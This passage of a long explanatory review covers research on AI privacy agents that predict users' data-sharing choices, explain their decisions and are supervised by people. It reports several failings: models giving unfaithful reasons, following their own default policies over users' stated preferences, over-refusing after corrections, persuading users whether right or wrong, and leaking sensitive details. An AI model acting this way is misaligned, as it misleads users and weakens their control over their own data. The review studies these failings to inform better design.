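With the loss values from the restaurant case, this selective agent has an average loss between 0.40 and 0.52 per request, depending on which kind of mistake it makes. That is probably a little better than asking every time, because the agent asks the person a quarter fewer questions.

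The language model's confidence seems to have been the weak part. When the agent relied on that alone, it reached 89.9% accuracy at 18.8% coverage. Collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of similar people, reached 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage on its own and also beat the two methods combined. Wu and colleagues wanted the language model as well because collaborative filtering can't handle a type of data it has never seen. Collaborative filtering also requires pooling many people's privacy decisions, which brings the risks of profiling them.

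Many of the agent's correct predictions were about data on which almost everyone agreed. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, which most participants were happy to share. Its accuracy was 63.6% for employment details and only 59.1% for payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that participants would have approved. Participants disagreed most about these kinds of data, so guessing from what people generally want helped little.

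This makes the coverage figure weaker evidence of personalisation, but the coverage is just as useful. Ruth benefits from not having to answer a prompt about her taste in films, even if the agent shares it because nobody minds sharing that information.

### The people an agent predicts badly

Accuracy also varied widely between people. The predictor built by Wu and colleagues was right about every decision for 12.7% of participants. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

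The predictor's accuracy for one participant was 49.0%, about as good as a coin toss. This person generally shared data in smart home, travel and health tasks and generally refused in social, financial and shopping tasks. The pattern is clear enough to a human reader, but the predictor tended to carry over whatever was most common in the person's history. When that history was mostly health and travel tasks, it predicted that the person would share financial data too.

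Trust in AI, frequency of use and stated concern about privacy did not differ significantly between the best- and worst-predicted groups. The amount of history did differ, averaging 11.7 past tasks for the best-predicted group and 9.4 for the worst. People in the worst-predicted group also varied more from one area of life to another. Collaborative filtering contributed to the wrong predictions for this group. Its suggestions were right 89.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the best-predicted group, and the language model tended to follow the wrong ones.

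Wu and colleagues also looked at the ten participants whose answers varied most within a single area. All ten rated privacy as very important, and they would typically share a savings goal but not a bank account number. People who draw such distinctions use their right to choose more fully than people who always give the same answer, and an agent is likely to serve them worse.

Ruth therefore can't infer much from an average of 85% about how well an agent would predict her own choices. She could find out by taking the same test. The agent would record its guesses for her next thirty requests, let her answer them without seeing the guesses, and then show her how often it wrongly guessed that she would allow a request and how often it wrongly guessed that she would refuse one.

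### Reasoning from earlier decisions

ARIEL, the system that Flemings and colleagues published in December 2025, decides only when one of the user's earlier decisions logically settles the new request. Their main example is a bank that asks for part of a customer's Social Security number to open a checking account. The customer has already agreed to share her full number with the same bank for the same purpose, so she should be willing to share part of it.

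ARIEL reaches this conclusion in four steps:

1. **Build the ladders.** A language model reads the user's past decisions and produces what the paper calls ontologies, which in practice are ladders of levels. One ranks types of data by how sensitive this user seems to find them. Others rank recipients by trust, senders by their authority to pass on data, and purposes by how relevant and well safeguarded they are. Where her decisions give no guidance, the model falls back on general norms.
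2. **Find and place the precedents.** ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from the new one in at most one of the parameters of contextual integrity. Here only the data type differs. The language model places "partial number" and "full number" on the ladder for data types.
3. **Apply the entailment rule.** An approval carries over to requests at the same level or lower. A refusal carries over to requests at the same level or higher.
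4. **Count the votes.** Each precedent that settles the request counts as one vote for sharing or refusing, and the majority decides. If there is a tie, or no precedent applies, ARIEL escalates the request to the user.

If the partial number is on a lower level than the full one, the rule gives these results:

| Earlier decision | New request | ARIEL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| approved the full number | partial number | share |
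| refused the partial number | full number | refuse |
| refused the full number | partial number | ask the user |
| approved the partial number | full number | ask the user |

Permission to give a number to the bank would not extend to a tax official who asks for the same number, because both the recipient and the purpose have changed.

The rule is exact, but what it applies to depends on the language model. One of the published ladders has six levels for data types, and the fifth is "Sensitive personal and location information". Both versions of the Social Security number would probably be at that level. Approving the full number would still approve the partial one, but refusing the full number would now also refuse the partial one, even though the bank's customer might have been willing to give four digits.

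### Better judgement or better escalation

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys. One asked people in the UK about data that a smart-home voice assistant might pass on, and the other asked about the sharing of student records. They gave the agent 60 of each person's answers and tested it on 10 hidden ones, for a total of 5,000 test requests from 500 people in the smart-home survey and 3,020 from 302 people in the education survey. They dropped neutral and unclear answers. Neither survey had described an AI agent acting for the participant.

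They report F1 scores. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of requests the agent approved that the person would also have approved, and the share of requests the person would have approved that the agent did approve. An agent therefore can't do well by approving almost everything or almost nothing.

The main comparison is with plain prompting, in which the language model sees the same past decisions and judges the new request directly, and may answer "undetermined". Among the three large models tested, the biggest improvement came with GPT-5 on the education survey, where the F1 score for approvals rose from 74.4% to 84.8%. The paper highlights this as a 40.6% reduction in error, since the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 25.6 points to 15.2.

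However, ARIEL also answered far fewer questions. GPT-5 with plain prompting escalated 2% of the education requests, while ARIEL escalated 47%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL escalated 24% of smart-home requests and 44% of education requests. An agent that skips the hard questions will score better on the rest even if its judgement is no better.

Flemings and colleagues also scored plain prompting on only the requests that ARIEL decided itself, so their figures can be used to separate the two effects. In that comparison, the plain model could not answer "undetermined".

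| Survey and model | ARIEL's coverage | Plain prompting, own choice of requests | Plain prompting, ARIEL's requests | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 82.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 76% | 80.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 83.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 75.5 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Education, GPT-5 | 53% | 74.4 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
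| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

On the smart-home survey, the last two columns are almost the same for Gemini and Claude, so ARIEL's gain over the plain model came from choosing which requests to judge rather than from judging them better. On the education survey, ARIEL also judged the same requests better, by 2 to 5 points. For GPT-5, the headline case, about three quarters of the improvement comes from leaving the harder requests to the person. For refusals, the differences on the same requests were at most about 2 points.

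The result still has some value, because deciding when to ask is at least half of what a privacy agent has to do, and the language models were poor at it. GPT-5 was told it could answer "undetermined" but did so for only 79 of the 5,000 smart-home requests. ARIEL's rule identified a group of requests on which the plain models did much worse.

The evaluation does not compare ARIEL with an ordinary model that escalates equally often, for example by handing back the 24% of requests it is least certain about. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would narrow the gap. The user may also become habituated to answering requests. If almost half of all requests still come back to her after she has answered 60, her later answers may be less reliable as precedents.

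ARIEL raised the F1 score for smart-home approvals from 62.5% to 75.5% with Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a personal device. A user could therefore keep her history of refusals on her own phone.

### Thin, contradictory and outdated histories

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes on the smart-home survey. Ten came from a badly ordered ladder. For example, if housemates appeared only once in someone's history, the model had little evidence of how far that person trusted them. Another five occurred because the model put a value on the wrong level. More history would help with some of these mistakes. Cutting the history from 60 decisions to 20 lowered ARIEL's score for approvals by 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for plain prompting, but ARIEL could also settle far fewer requests.

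In the remaining five mistakes, the person's own decisions conflicted. One participant refused to let the assistant give bank details to a finance app for making transactions, but accepted the same disclosure with no purpose stated. Under ARIEL's logic, a request with no stated purpose should be harder to accept. The record doesn't show whether the participant slipped or had a reason. Perhaps the word "transactions" made them think of a voice assistant spending their money, and the vaguer request did not.

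A majority vote is a poor way to handle such conflicts. If three precedents favour sharing and two oppose it, ARIEL shares, as it would if all five agreed. An agent that treated the three-to-two split as a 60% chance of approval would ask the person under the cost-based thresholds. Flemings and colleagues note that a designer could make ARIEL escalate whenever precedents conflict. This would lower its coverage, but it seems a better default, because a contradiction is a sign that the person still has something to decide.

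People's preferences also change, and ARIEL cannot detect when they do. It gives a decision from five years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. The tests could not reveal this problem because participants answered everything in a single questionnaire, so the "past" and "future" decisions were made at the same time. Flemings and colleagues suggest occasional check-ins, much as Carter does for profiles.

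An agent's own behavior can change its user's preferences. Wu and colleagues found that 17.2% of participants never chose "always share" when the assistant asked only for necessary data, compared with 25.6% when it also asked for data it didn't need. Choices a user made before an agent's first bad mistake may therefore not predict well what they will accept afterwards. Telling the agent about the change may not be enough, since *P-ContextBench* (2026) describes earlier tests in which leading language models had trouble with changing preferences even when the conversation stated them explicitly.

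Finally, ARIEL assumes that requests are honest. Suppose Ruth has let a restaurant have her phone number to confirm a booking. If the restaurant later asks for the number again, giving the same purpose but intending to use it for marketing, ARIEL approves the request because she approved the earlier one. Flemings and colleagues leave the detection of malicious requests to other parts of the system, so their results show how the agent would perform when nobody tries to exploit its rules.

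ARIEL can at least show which earlier decision and which rule led to an answer. Flemings and colleagues propose an interface for showing this but did not test the explanations with users, so their results don't show whether people would understand them or notice a badly ordered ladder.

### Newer tests and newer models

Later work suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem, because they would still lack information about the person. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict the answers of 1,000 people from five published surveys. The models received people's attitudes to privacy and experience with AI, and in some tests their demographics, but none of their past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference.

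One of the five surveys was Wu and colleagues' study, with all four possible answers included. Gemini matched 42.7% of participants' answers. Predicting the most common answer to each question matched 54.0%, but had the unfair advantage of using the participants' own answers to the same questions. Wu and colleagues' predictor without history had matched 66.9% when the only possible answers were "always" and "never". The methods differ, but part of the drop surely comes from restoring the answers in which people asked to be consulted.

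People's stated attitudes were often a worse guide to their choices than their experience with AI. The models also did worst on people who used AI heavily. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated heavy use as a sign of willingness to share, when many of these people were more restrictive. An individual user could reasonably resent this kind of demographic guess.

Past decisions predict people's choices better. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned each person's answers into a short written profile, tested several versions against the answers it already had, and revised the best one. On the smart-home survey that ARIEL used, such profiles correctly predicted up to 87% of the answers withheld from the model. In Flemings and colleagues' sample from that survey, always refusing would have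 matched about 65% of answers. The profiles did about as well as the full record of answers and were up to twenty times shorter, so a user could more easily read and correct her profile.

Fawaz and colleagues also show that a model can predict a population's choices correctly and still be wrong about individuals. One question asked whether the assistant could share thermostat history with an entertainment app. Of 54 people, 47 said no and 7 said yes, and the model predicted exactly those totals. But it was right about only 50 of them, so it must have predicted yes for two people who said no, and no for two who said yes. The totals would be good enough for a study of public opinion, but an agent acting on these predictions would have shared the data of two people who had refused. On a question with a real trade-off, whether to share sleeping hours with a fitness app, the model was right about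 41 of 58 people.

The same profiles give some evidence about changing preferences. Profiles from one survey reproduced the overall results of another survey from a few years earlier or later, but less well when the surveys were almost a decade apart.

*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that predictions can ignore how permissions depend on each other. For example, an agent can't place an order unless it may also use the credit card. The paper's model never gives a permission a higher probability than those it depends on, so it can't predict that a user would allow the order but forbid the card. When the paper reuses Wu and colleagues' data, a negative label means that the person has not allowed automatic sharing, which is different from a refusal. This seems a better thing to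 predict, because an agent should act alone only if the person has allowed it.

They also identify a mathematical limit on learning from past decisions. The bound they prove on the prediction error includes a term for how far the decisions people have made differ from those they would make on other requests. If people with the same observed characteristics leave records mostly when they approve requests, the agent will overestimate their willingness to share, and adding more users with the same gap in their records won't correct the error.

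### A correct prediction is not permission

An answer such as "Yes, but ask me next time" contains a choice about the data and a choice about who decides, and a test of whether an agent can predict yes or no measures only the first. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants asked to be consulted next time in 55.5% of their answers. An agent that predicted every yes and no correctly and acted without consulting them would make no wrongful disclosures or refusals, but it would ignore those requests.

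The agent can't assume that those participants would stop wanting to be consulted, for the same reason that it can't treat a likely approval as an approval. Their preference may not be firm, though. Asking to be consulted took no effort in a survey, and some might change their minds after a week of prompts.

A better test would hide all four answers. It would count automatic sharing as correct only if the person had chosen "always share", and count asking the person as correct if they wanted to be asked. Escalation would then no longer count as a failure to predict, and an agent could not raise its score by making decisions that people wanted to make themselves.

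The tests also don't check whether an agent follows a person's preferences when it acts. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) found that agents explicitly given a user's privacy preferences might still follow their own default policy about what to disclose. An agent that correctly answers on a questionnaire that Ruth keeps her health information private could still put that information in an email because it seems relevant.

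Accuracy is still worth measuring, because an agent that often mispredicts Ruth's choices can't respect them when it acts alone. A test on her own history would show her where it goes wrong. Good predictions can also reduce her work while leaving the decision to her. Cui and colleagues imagine an agent that collects the actions a user would probably authorise and presents them together for approval. Ruth would then give permission herself, although she might read a long list no more carefully than a cookie banner.

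## Studies of people reading the agent's reasons

A test on past choices counts an agent as wrong whenever it disagrees with the recorded answer. But the person may have answered carelessly, and might prefer the agent's decision after hearing the reasons for it. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected people's decisions about phone permissions, showed them what a language model had decided on their behalf and why, and asked whether they agreed.

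### A written statement instead of a history

The 307 participants, smartphone users in the US and the UK, imagined setting up an automatic permission assistant. They answered four questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they traded privacy against convenience, which information they found sensitive, and what made them trust others. Each person's answers formed a "privacy statement", which took a median of 8.3 minutes to write. Some statements were blunt, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs."

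Each participant then decided on 52 requests from well-known apps for access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Most requests named only the app and the permission. The rest described a situation, such as Duolingo offering three days of its premium version in exchange for the user's contacts. After the researchers set aside answers such as "not sure", 14,682 decisions remained.

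GPT-4o matched 66.5% of these decisions without the statements and 70.4% with them. The average gain was small, but the effect varied widely between people, from a rise of 55 percentage points for one participant to a fall of 33 for another. Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten participants whose statements reduced agreement the most. Some had written a strong statement and then decided the opposite way. Others had written a balanced statement and made mixed decisions, which gives a model little information for predicting their choices.

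The statements also made GPT-4o more cautious. Wrongful sharing fell from 16.4% of all decisions to 10.4%, while wrongful refusal rose from 17.2% to 19.2%.

### The 611 disagreements

While participants worked through the requests, GPT-4o decided the same requests based on their statements. The researchers showed each participant up to eight of the model's decisions, each with a written reason, and collected 1,298 responses. Participants agreed with 73% of the decisions they saw. That figure means little by itself, because the researchers deliberately included both decisions that matched the participant's own and decisions that didn't.

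The informative cases are the 611 in which one of them had allowed the request and the other had refused it.

| Participant's first answer | Model's decision | Cases | Sided with the model | Disagreed with the model | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | refuse | 326 | 59.8% | 30.7% | 9.5% |
| allow once | refuse | 65 | 64.6% | 24.6% | 10.8% |
| deny | allow | 220 | 27.3% | 64.1% | 8.6% |
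| all | | 611 | 48.6% | 42.1% | 9.3% |

After reading the reasons, people switched to the model's choice in almost half the cases where they had first chosen differently. They switched more than twice as often when the model's choice was stricter than theirs as when it was more lenient.

Groschupp and colleagues use these responses to revise the model's score upwards. For requests without a described situation, the model matched 71% of first answers. Where it disagreed with people, 55% of the feedback favoured the model, so they count 55% of the remaining 29% as matches too, which gives 87%. Similar calculations for other kinds of request, some using an expected answer instead of feedback, produce the paper's overall estimate of 79% to 99%. The calculations based on feedback assume that when people came round to the model's answer, it reflected what they wanted better than their own first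 answer did, but some of them may simply have given way to a well-written paragraph.

### Correcting a careless answer

Some of the first answers were surely careless. The researchers had set an expected answer in advance for twelve of the described situations. Six requests were essential to what the user was doing, such as camera access for a video call, and the expected answer was to allow them. The other six had no apparent benefit or no connection with the task, such as Instagram asking for the camera when the user likes a post. Participants refused these only 55% of the time.

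On these twelve requests, the participant and the model gave different answers 518 times, and the model gave the expected answer in 86% of those cases. A person who lets Instagram use the camera in order to like a post has probably not thought about it, and a sentence pointing out the mismatch helps them. The reasons participants picked also suggest that some of them learned something. When people changed their answer from "deny" to "allow", the most common reason (46%) was that the model had taken account of how the app works.

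If the standard is the choice a person would make when informed, the agent's answers in these cases met it better than people's first answers did. But the researchers set the expected answers themselves, and only for the clearest cases. For most of the study's requests, which had no expected answer, the only evidence that the model was right is that people agreed with it after reading its arguments.

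### Giving way to an argument

Participants disagreed with the model in two of the 539 responses where it had matched their first answer. This casts doubt on whether they were using the model's reasons to reconsider. If they were, a few more should have noticed that they and the model had made the same mistake. They seem to have looked for faults mainly when the model contradicted them.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) observed the same habit directly in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. They spent about half as long on that last step when the AI agreed with them. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, in a case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not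 follow the instruction.

The difference between 59.8% and 27.3% shows that the model couldn't persuade people of everything equally well, but it doesn't settle the matter either. No app stops working when someone refuses a permission in a survey, and refusing may feel like the more responsible answer. People could therefore have been easier to persuade to refuse even if their first answers weren't wrong.

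Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot distinguish genuine correctness from mere persuasiveness". Every participant read the model's reason before responding, and none read a reason for the opposite decision. The researchers also asked about the decision and its justification in a single question to keep the survey short. A participant who liked the justification but not the decision had no clear way to answer, although a follow-up question asking participants to explain their answers helps a little.

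Studies outside privacy make the worry more serious. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought it right to do so, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The advice influenced people's judgments, and adding an argument had no measurable effect on that influence. Yet those who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible when it came with an argument (4.3 versus 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6).

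A trolley dilemma has no agreed answer, so nobody can say which of these people the advice misled. Spillner and colleagues used a task with right answers. When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Written explanations removed most of that ability for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

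In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 320 people, who judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral written explanation than when it was shown alone, but their answers were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came when the AI was wrong.

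People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science and logic puzzles with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they never saw the answers, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and the chatbot's track record made no reliable difference. Users of privacy agents usually don't see how the advice turned out either. Ruth rarely finds out what a company did with her location, so she has little chance to learn that her agent's reasons are poor.

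This shows that Groschupp's study might have found a figure close to 48.6% even if the reasons had been worthless, though the participants weren't necessarily wrong to change sides.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A study could tell correction from persuasion if it varied which side the reasons supported. Participants would first answer each request by themselves, as they did for Groschupp and colleagues. The software would then choose at random what to show them before they answered again:

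- only the request, for a second look
- the model's decision without reasons
- the model's decision with its reasons
- the opposite decision, with equally fluent reasons

The same model would write both sets of reasons and could use only true statements. Other people would rate the texts beforehand to check that neither set was longer or better written.

The second look would show how many first answers were slips that people correct unaided. The bare decision would show how much people defer to the agent regardless of its reasons, which Krügel and colleagues' results suggest could be a lot. The main comparison would be among people who read reasons against their own first answer. If many more of them switch when the reasons support the model's real decision than when they support the opposite, the real reasons contain something that helps people choose. If they switch about equally often,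 the agent could have obtained either answer by arguing for it. People seem to give up an "allow" more easily than a "deny", so the requests should include plenty that the model really would allow.

Thoughtful participants could produce an even result, since they might find both cases convincing when a request is finely balanced. But the agent would then be making the choice by deciding which case to present, so it should present both or neither.

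Asking participants about the same requests again a week later, with the relevant facts but no recommendation, would also help. Someone who changed their answer because they had overlooked that Instagram doesn't need camera access to register a like should still refuse. Those who just went along with the model might return to their original answer, although persuasion can last too.

### No wrongful sharing, at a price

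Groschupp and colleagues also tested a version of their agent that decides only when it is confident, measured by the probability GPT-4o assigned to the words of its decision. With a threshold of 100% for sharing and 50% for refusing, it decided 64.3% of the requests and never shared anything the participant would have withheld. But it also refused about 2,800 requests that the participant would have allowed, which was 30% of the decisions it made.

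The paper's other figures show how the agent managed this. Participants refused about 56% of the requests. The personalised model would have wrongly shared 10% and wrongly refused 19%, so it refused about 65% in total (56 − 10 + 19), which is almost exactly the coverage. The setting therefore lets through practically all of the model's refusals and hands nearly all of its approvals back to the person. An agent that shares almost nothing by itself has little chance to share wrongly, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model's confidence picks out safe approvals.

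This arrangement may still be sensible. With the penalties from the restaurant example, its average loss is about 0.56 per request, compared with 1.43 if the model decides everything and 0.50 if a careful person answers every prompt. It also suits European law, which lets software refuse much more readily than consent. But users would have to tolerate an agent that gets three in ten of its own decisions wrong, always in a way that stops an app from working.

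Some of those users might accept the refusal if they read the reason, as about 60% of those who had first chosen "allow" did in the survey. But an agent that refuses silently leaves its reasons in a log, and a user may notice only that the map no longer shows her location.

The thresholds may not carry over to other models. GPT-4o's confidence was higher on requests where more participants had made the same decision as the model, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4.1's confidence showed almost no such correlation (−0.02), and these probabilities were not available for GPT-5. A provider that upgraded the model and kept the old thresholds could lose the protection without noticing.

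### What the model learned from corrections

Users expect that an agent they have corrected will do better next time. Groschupp and colleagues simulated such corrections by giving GPT-4o eight of a participant's decisions along with the privacy statement, then testing it on the rest. Its agreement with the participant fell by about one percentage point. Wrongful sharing fell by 5 to 7 points, but wrongful refusal rose by 7 to 8.

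Written complaints did slightly more. Of the participants who commented on the model's decisions, 71 had written something specific enough to act on.

| What the model received | Agreement | Wrongful sharing | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| written feedback | +1.0 | −6.6 | +5.6 |
| written feedback and eight decisions | +1.4 | −9.0 | +7.6 |

The figures are changes in percentage points compared with the privacy statement alone. Anyone who thinks wrongful sharing is five times as bad as wrongful refusal would welcome these changes. But they look more like a general shift towards refusing than like the model learning what a particular person is willing to share. The eight decisions were fairly balanced between approvals and refusals, so participants hadn't, on the whole, been teaching the model to refuse. A designer could get a similar shift by raising the threshold for sharing, without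 asking users for corrections.

This could be maddening for someone like Ruth. If she overrides a refusal because she wants the rain map, and the agent responds by refusing more of her other requests, she has a good reason to stop correcting it. But eight decisions from one sitting are a weak test. An agent in daily use would collect overrides for months, and it could ask which part of a decision was wrong.

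Learning from people who have just read the agent's reasons is also risky. Suppose Ruth allows a request, reads why the agent would have refused, and says she agrees. If the agent stores this as her preference, it may be storing its own advice. After a few rounds, it would match her recorded answers very well because its reasons had influenced them. A safer design would record her answers before and after she reads the reasons separately, and give more weight to the second only if she still holds to it later.

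### Whether the reason shown is the real one

A correction can also fail when the agent's stated reason is not what led to its decision. Ruth can rebut that reason completely, and the agent will still decide the same way next time. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

Results from Groschupp's study hint that the reasons did not always reflect how the decisions were made. Of 31 requests that more than two thirds of participants had refused, GPT-4o would have allowed three when given no privacy statement. With statements, it refused those three for only 35% of participants on average, compared with 91% for the other 28. The model's defaults evidently influenced decisions it was supposed to make on each person's behalf. A participant who read that such a decision suited their preferences would have been given a misleading explanation.

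The output format is another cause for caution, because it put the decision before the reason. If GPT-4o generated them in that order, the reason that participants read can't have guided the decision.

Models that reason at length before answering still have this problem to some extent. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarizes the early evidence. Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options, and found that this could change a model's answer without its written reasoning ever mentioning the cause. Lanham and colleagues cut out the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the reasoning.

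Later work found unfaithful reasoning without such tricks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for it each time. Models trained to reason before they reply did better but were still not fully faithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a good result on exam questions doesn't show that a model will be faithful when it explains privacy decisions. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the output it displays, which is normally all the user of a privacy agent will see.

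*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a check that would suit privacy agents well. The check changes the factor that the model's reasoning presents as decisive, then tests whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the agent refuses Ruth's weather app "because it requests your location in the background". The software can resubmit the request, this time for location only while the app is open. If the agent still refuses, background access was not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one. The agent could run this test before it shows a reason, using one more query. ARIEL partly avoids the problem of inaccurate reasons because it can display the rule and the earlier decision behind its answer.

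An agent's stated reason can be useful without being faithful. "This company sells location histories" may be true and may help Ruth decide, even if something else led the agent to refuse. A faithful reason can also be a bad one, and it then shows Ruth exactly what to override. She needs true and relevant facts to make the decision herself, but to correct the agent she needs to know why it decided as it did.

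### Assistants that explain privacy policies

Some assistants only explain what a company does with data and leave the decision to the user. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, built one on GPT-4o-mini. It retrieves a site's privacy policy, summarises it, looks for ways to opt out and answers questions. They randomly assigned 100 people to use it or to read a policy unaided.

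| Measure | Reading unaided | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Confidence in managing privacy (out of 5) | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the information (out of 5) | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 15.8 | 5.5 |

People with the assistant understood more and took a third of the time, which is an advantage over a document that hardly anyone reads. But the comprehension test had only three multiple-choice questions, and two of them offered "All of the above", which a participant might well have guessed. The paper's reported effect sizes for time and confidence are also much smaller than its own averages and spreads imply, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

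Confidence rose a great deal, but the study can't show whether it rose too much, because Sun and colleagues didn't compare each person's confidence with how much that person understood. Someone who answers two out of three questions correctly and feels almost fully in control of their privacy may be worse off than someone who knows they are confused.

Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, watched people more closely as they used a similar tool. Their browser extension, PRISMe, rates a site's policy with a green, yellow or red smiley and offers a dashboard and a chat for those who want to know more. The 22 participants liked it and said they understood policies better and had become more aware of privacy risks. The study had no comparison group, and it did not test comprehension or measure what people did afterwards. Several participants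 said that changing their habits would be hard.

The most useful result is a count of the assistant's errors. Participants asked 368 questions in the chat, and the researchers checked every reply. Five replies included something the model had made up, such as a claim that PayPal has outside auditors check how it anonymises data. Twelve left out relevant information, and another twelve repeated the policy's soothing language, such as TikTok's "trusted partners". That last fault matters for privacy agents in general, because the company that wants the data also writes the policy and can therefore influence the explanation a user reads.

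Freiberger and colleagues then changed the chat so that it answered from retrieved passages of the policy and said when it couldn't find enough information. They replayed 339 of the questions. The made-up claims and soothing language disappeared, and 185 of the 196 answers were correct and faithful to the policy. But the assistant declined to answer the other 143 questions. In 87 cases, declining was reasonable because the policy didn't address the question or was too vague. In 43, the assistant had failed to find the relevant passage or the question required reading the whole policy. For example, it missed a sentence about firewalls and encryption when someone asked about security.

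Some participants would have been more likely than others to notice the errors. Those who already knew about privacy asked for evidence from the policy. Three of the 22 mostly relied on the smiley and a quick summary, and Freiberger and colleagues consider such users among the most at risk from a wrong assessment. A privacy agent also has the most to offer these users, since they don't want to read much. Showing evidence next to an explanation helps only those who look at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which some participants caught the AI's mistakes by reading its explanations. On average, though, participants said they had used the explanations in 48% of cases when the AI was wrong and in 56% when it was right.

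Neither of the two policy assistants has been shown to improve people's privacy decisions. One task in the PRISMe study came close to testing this. Users compared four online bookshops that charged the same price, two with a green smiley and two with a red one. A second group could choose among the same shops without the extension. If both groups spent their own money, the difference between their choices would show whether the explanations affect what people do. A third group could see the smileys and explanations swapped between the shops. If they chose the shops PRISMe had originally rated badly as readily as the first group chose those it had rated well, they would be following the smiley regardless of what the policy contained.

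## Experiments with people supervising an agent

A person who can stop an agent is in control only if she notices when to stop it. Researchers have tested this by giving people an agent that reveals something private and checking whether they object. In most of these experiments, people see the message before the agent sends it, as John would have if his assistant had shown him the draft.

### Choosing between two replies

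Zhang, Guo and Li ran the first study of this kind in 2024. Each of their 300 American participants read one of six scenarios and wrote the reply or post they would normally send. In one scenario, the participant was updating their team on Slack and had notes that mentioned financial hardship. In another, the participant was helping a friend with a job opportunity and knew about another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants then read an agent's reply to the same situation and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or liked both.

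The researchers picked scenarios in which the agent's reply leaked every item they had labelled sensitive, so the study can't show how often agents leak. The survey did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. The researchers then listed the leaked items, explained who each one was about and who would learn it, and asked how harmful the disclosure would be. They treated these ratings as the participant's real preference. The ratings come close to the standard of informed choice, although asking about harm may itself make a disclosure seem harmful.

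In their own replies, participants disclosed on average 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. When they compared their replies with the agent's, 48% preferred the agent's or liked both. Zhang, Guo and Li report that average disclosure would have been 55.0% if the agent's reply had been sent in all those cases, and 38.4% if it had been sent only when participants preferred it.

People's own replies were not always good examples for an agent to copy. In the Slack scenario, they disclosed 42% of the information they later called harmful. One participant, playing a therapist, wrote a Facebook post that named the patient and misstated how long the patient had been sober.

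### Six kinds of supervisor

Zhang, Guo and Li then grouped participants by which reply they chose, whether they mentioned privacy, what they rated as harmful and how much they trusted the agent.

| Group | Share | Preferred reply | Later saw harm in the leak? | What mostly drove the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-minded | 28.3% | own | yes | privacy |
| Own voice, harm seen later | 12.7% | own | yes | sounding like themselves |
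| Own voice, no harm seen | 7.3% | own | no | sounding like themselves |
| Impressed, harm seen later | 21.3% | agent's or both | yes | a more useful, detailed reply |
| Impressed, no harm seen | 19.3% | agent's or both | no | a more useful, detailed reply |
| Leaked as much themselves | 9.7% | mixed | yes | rarely privacy |

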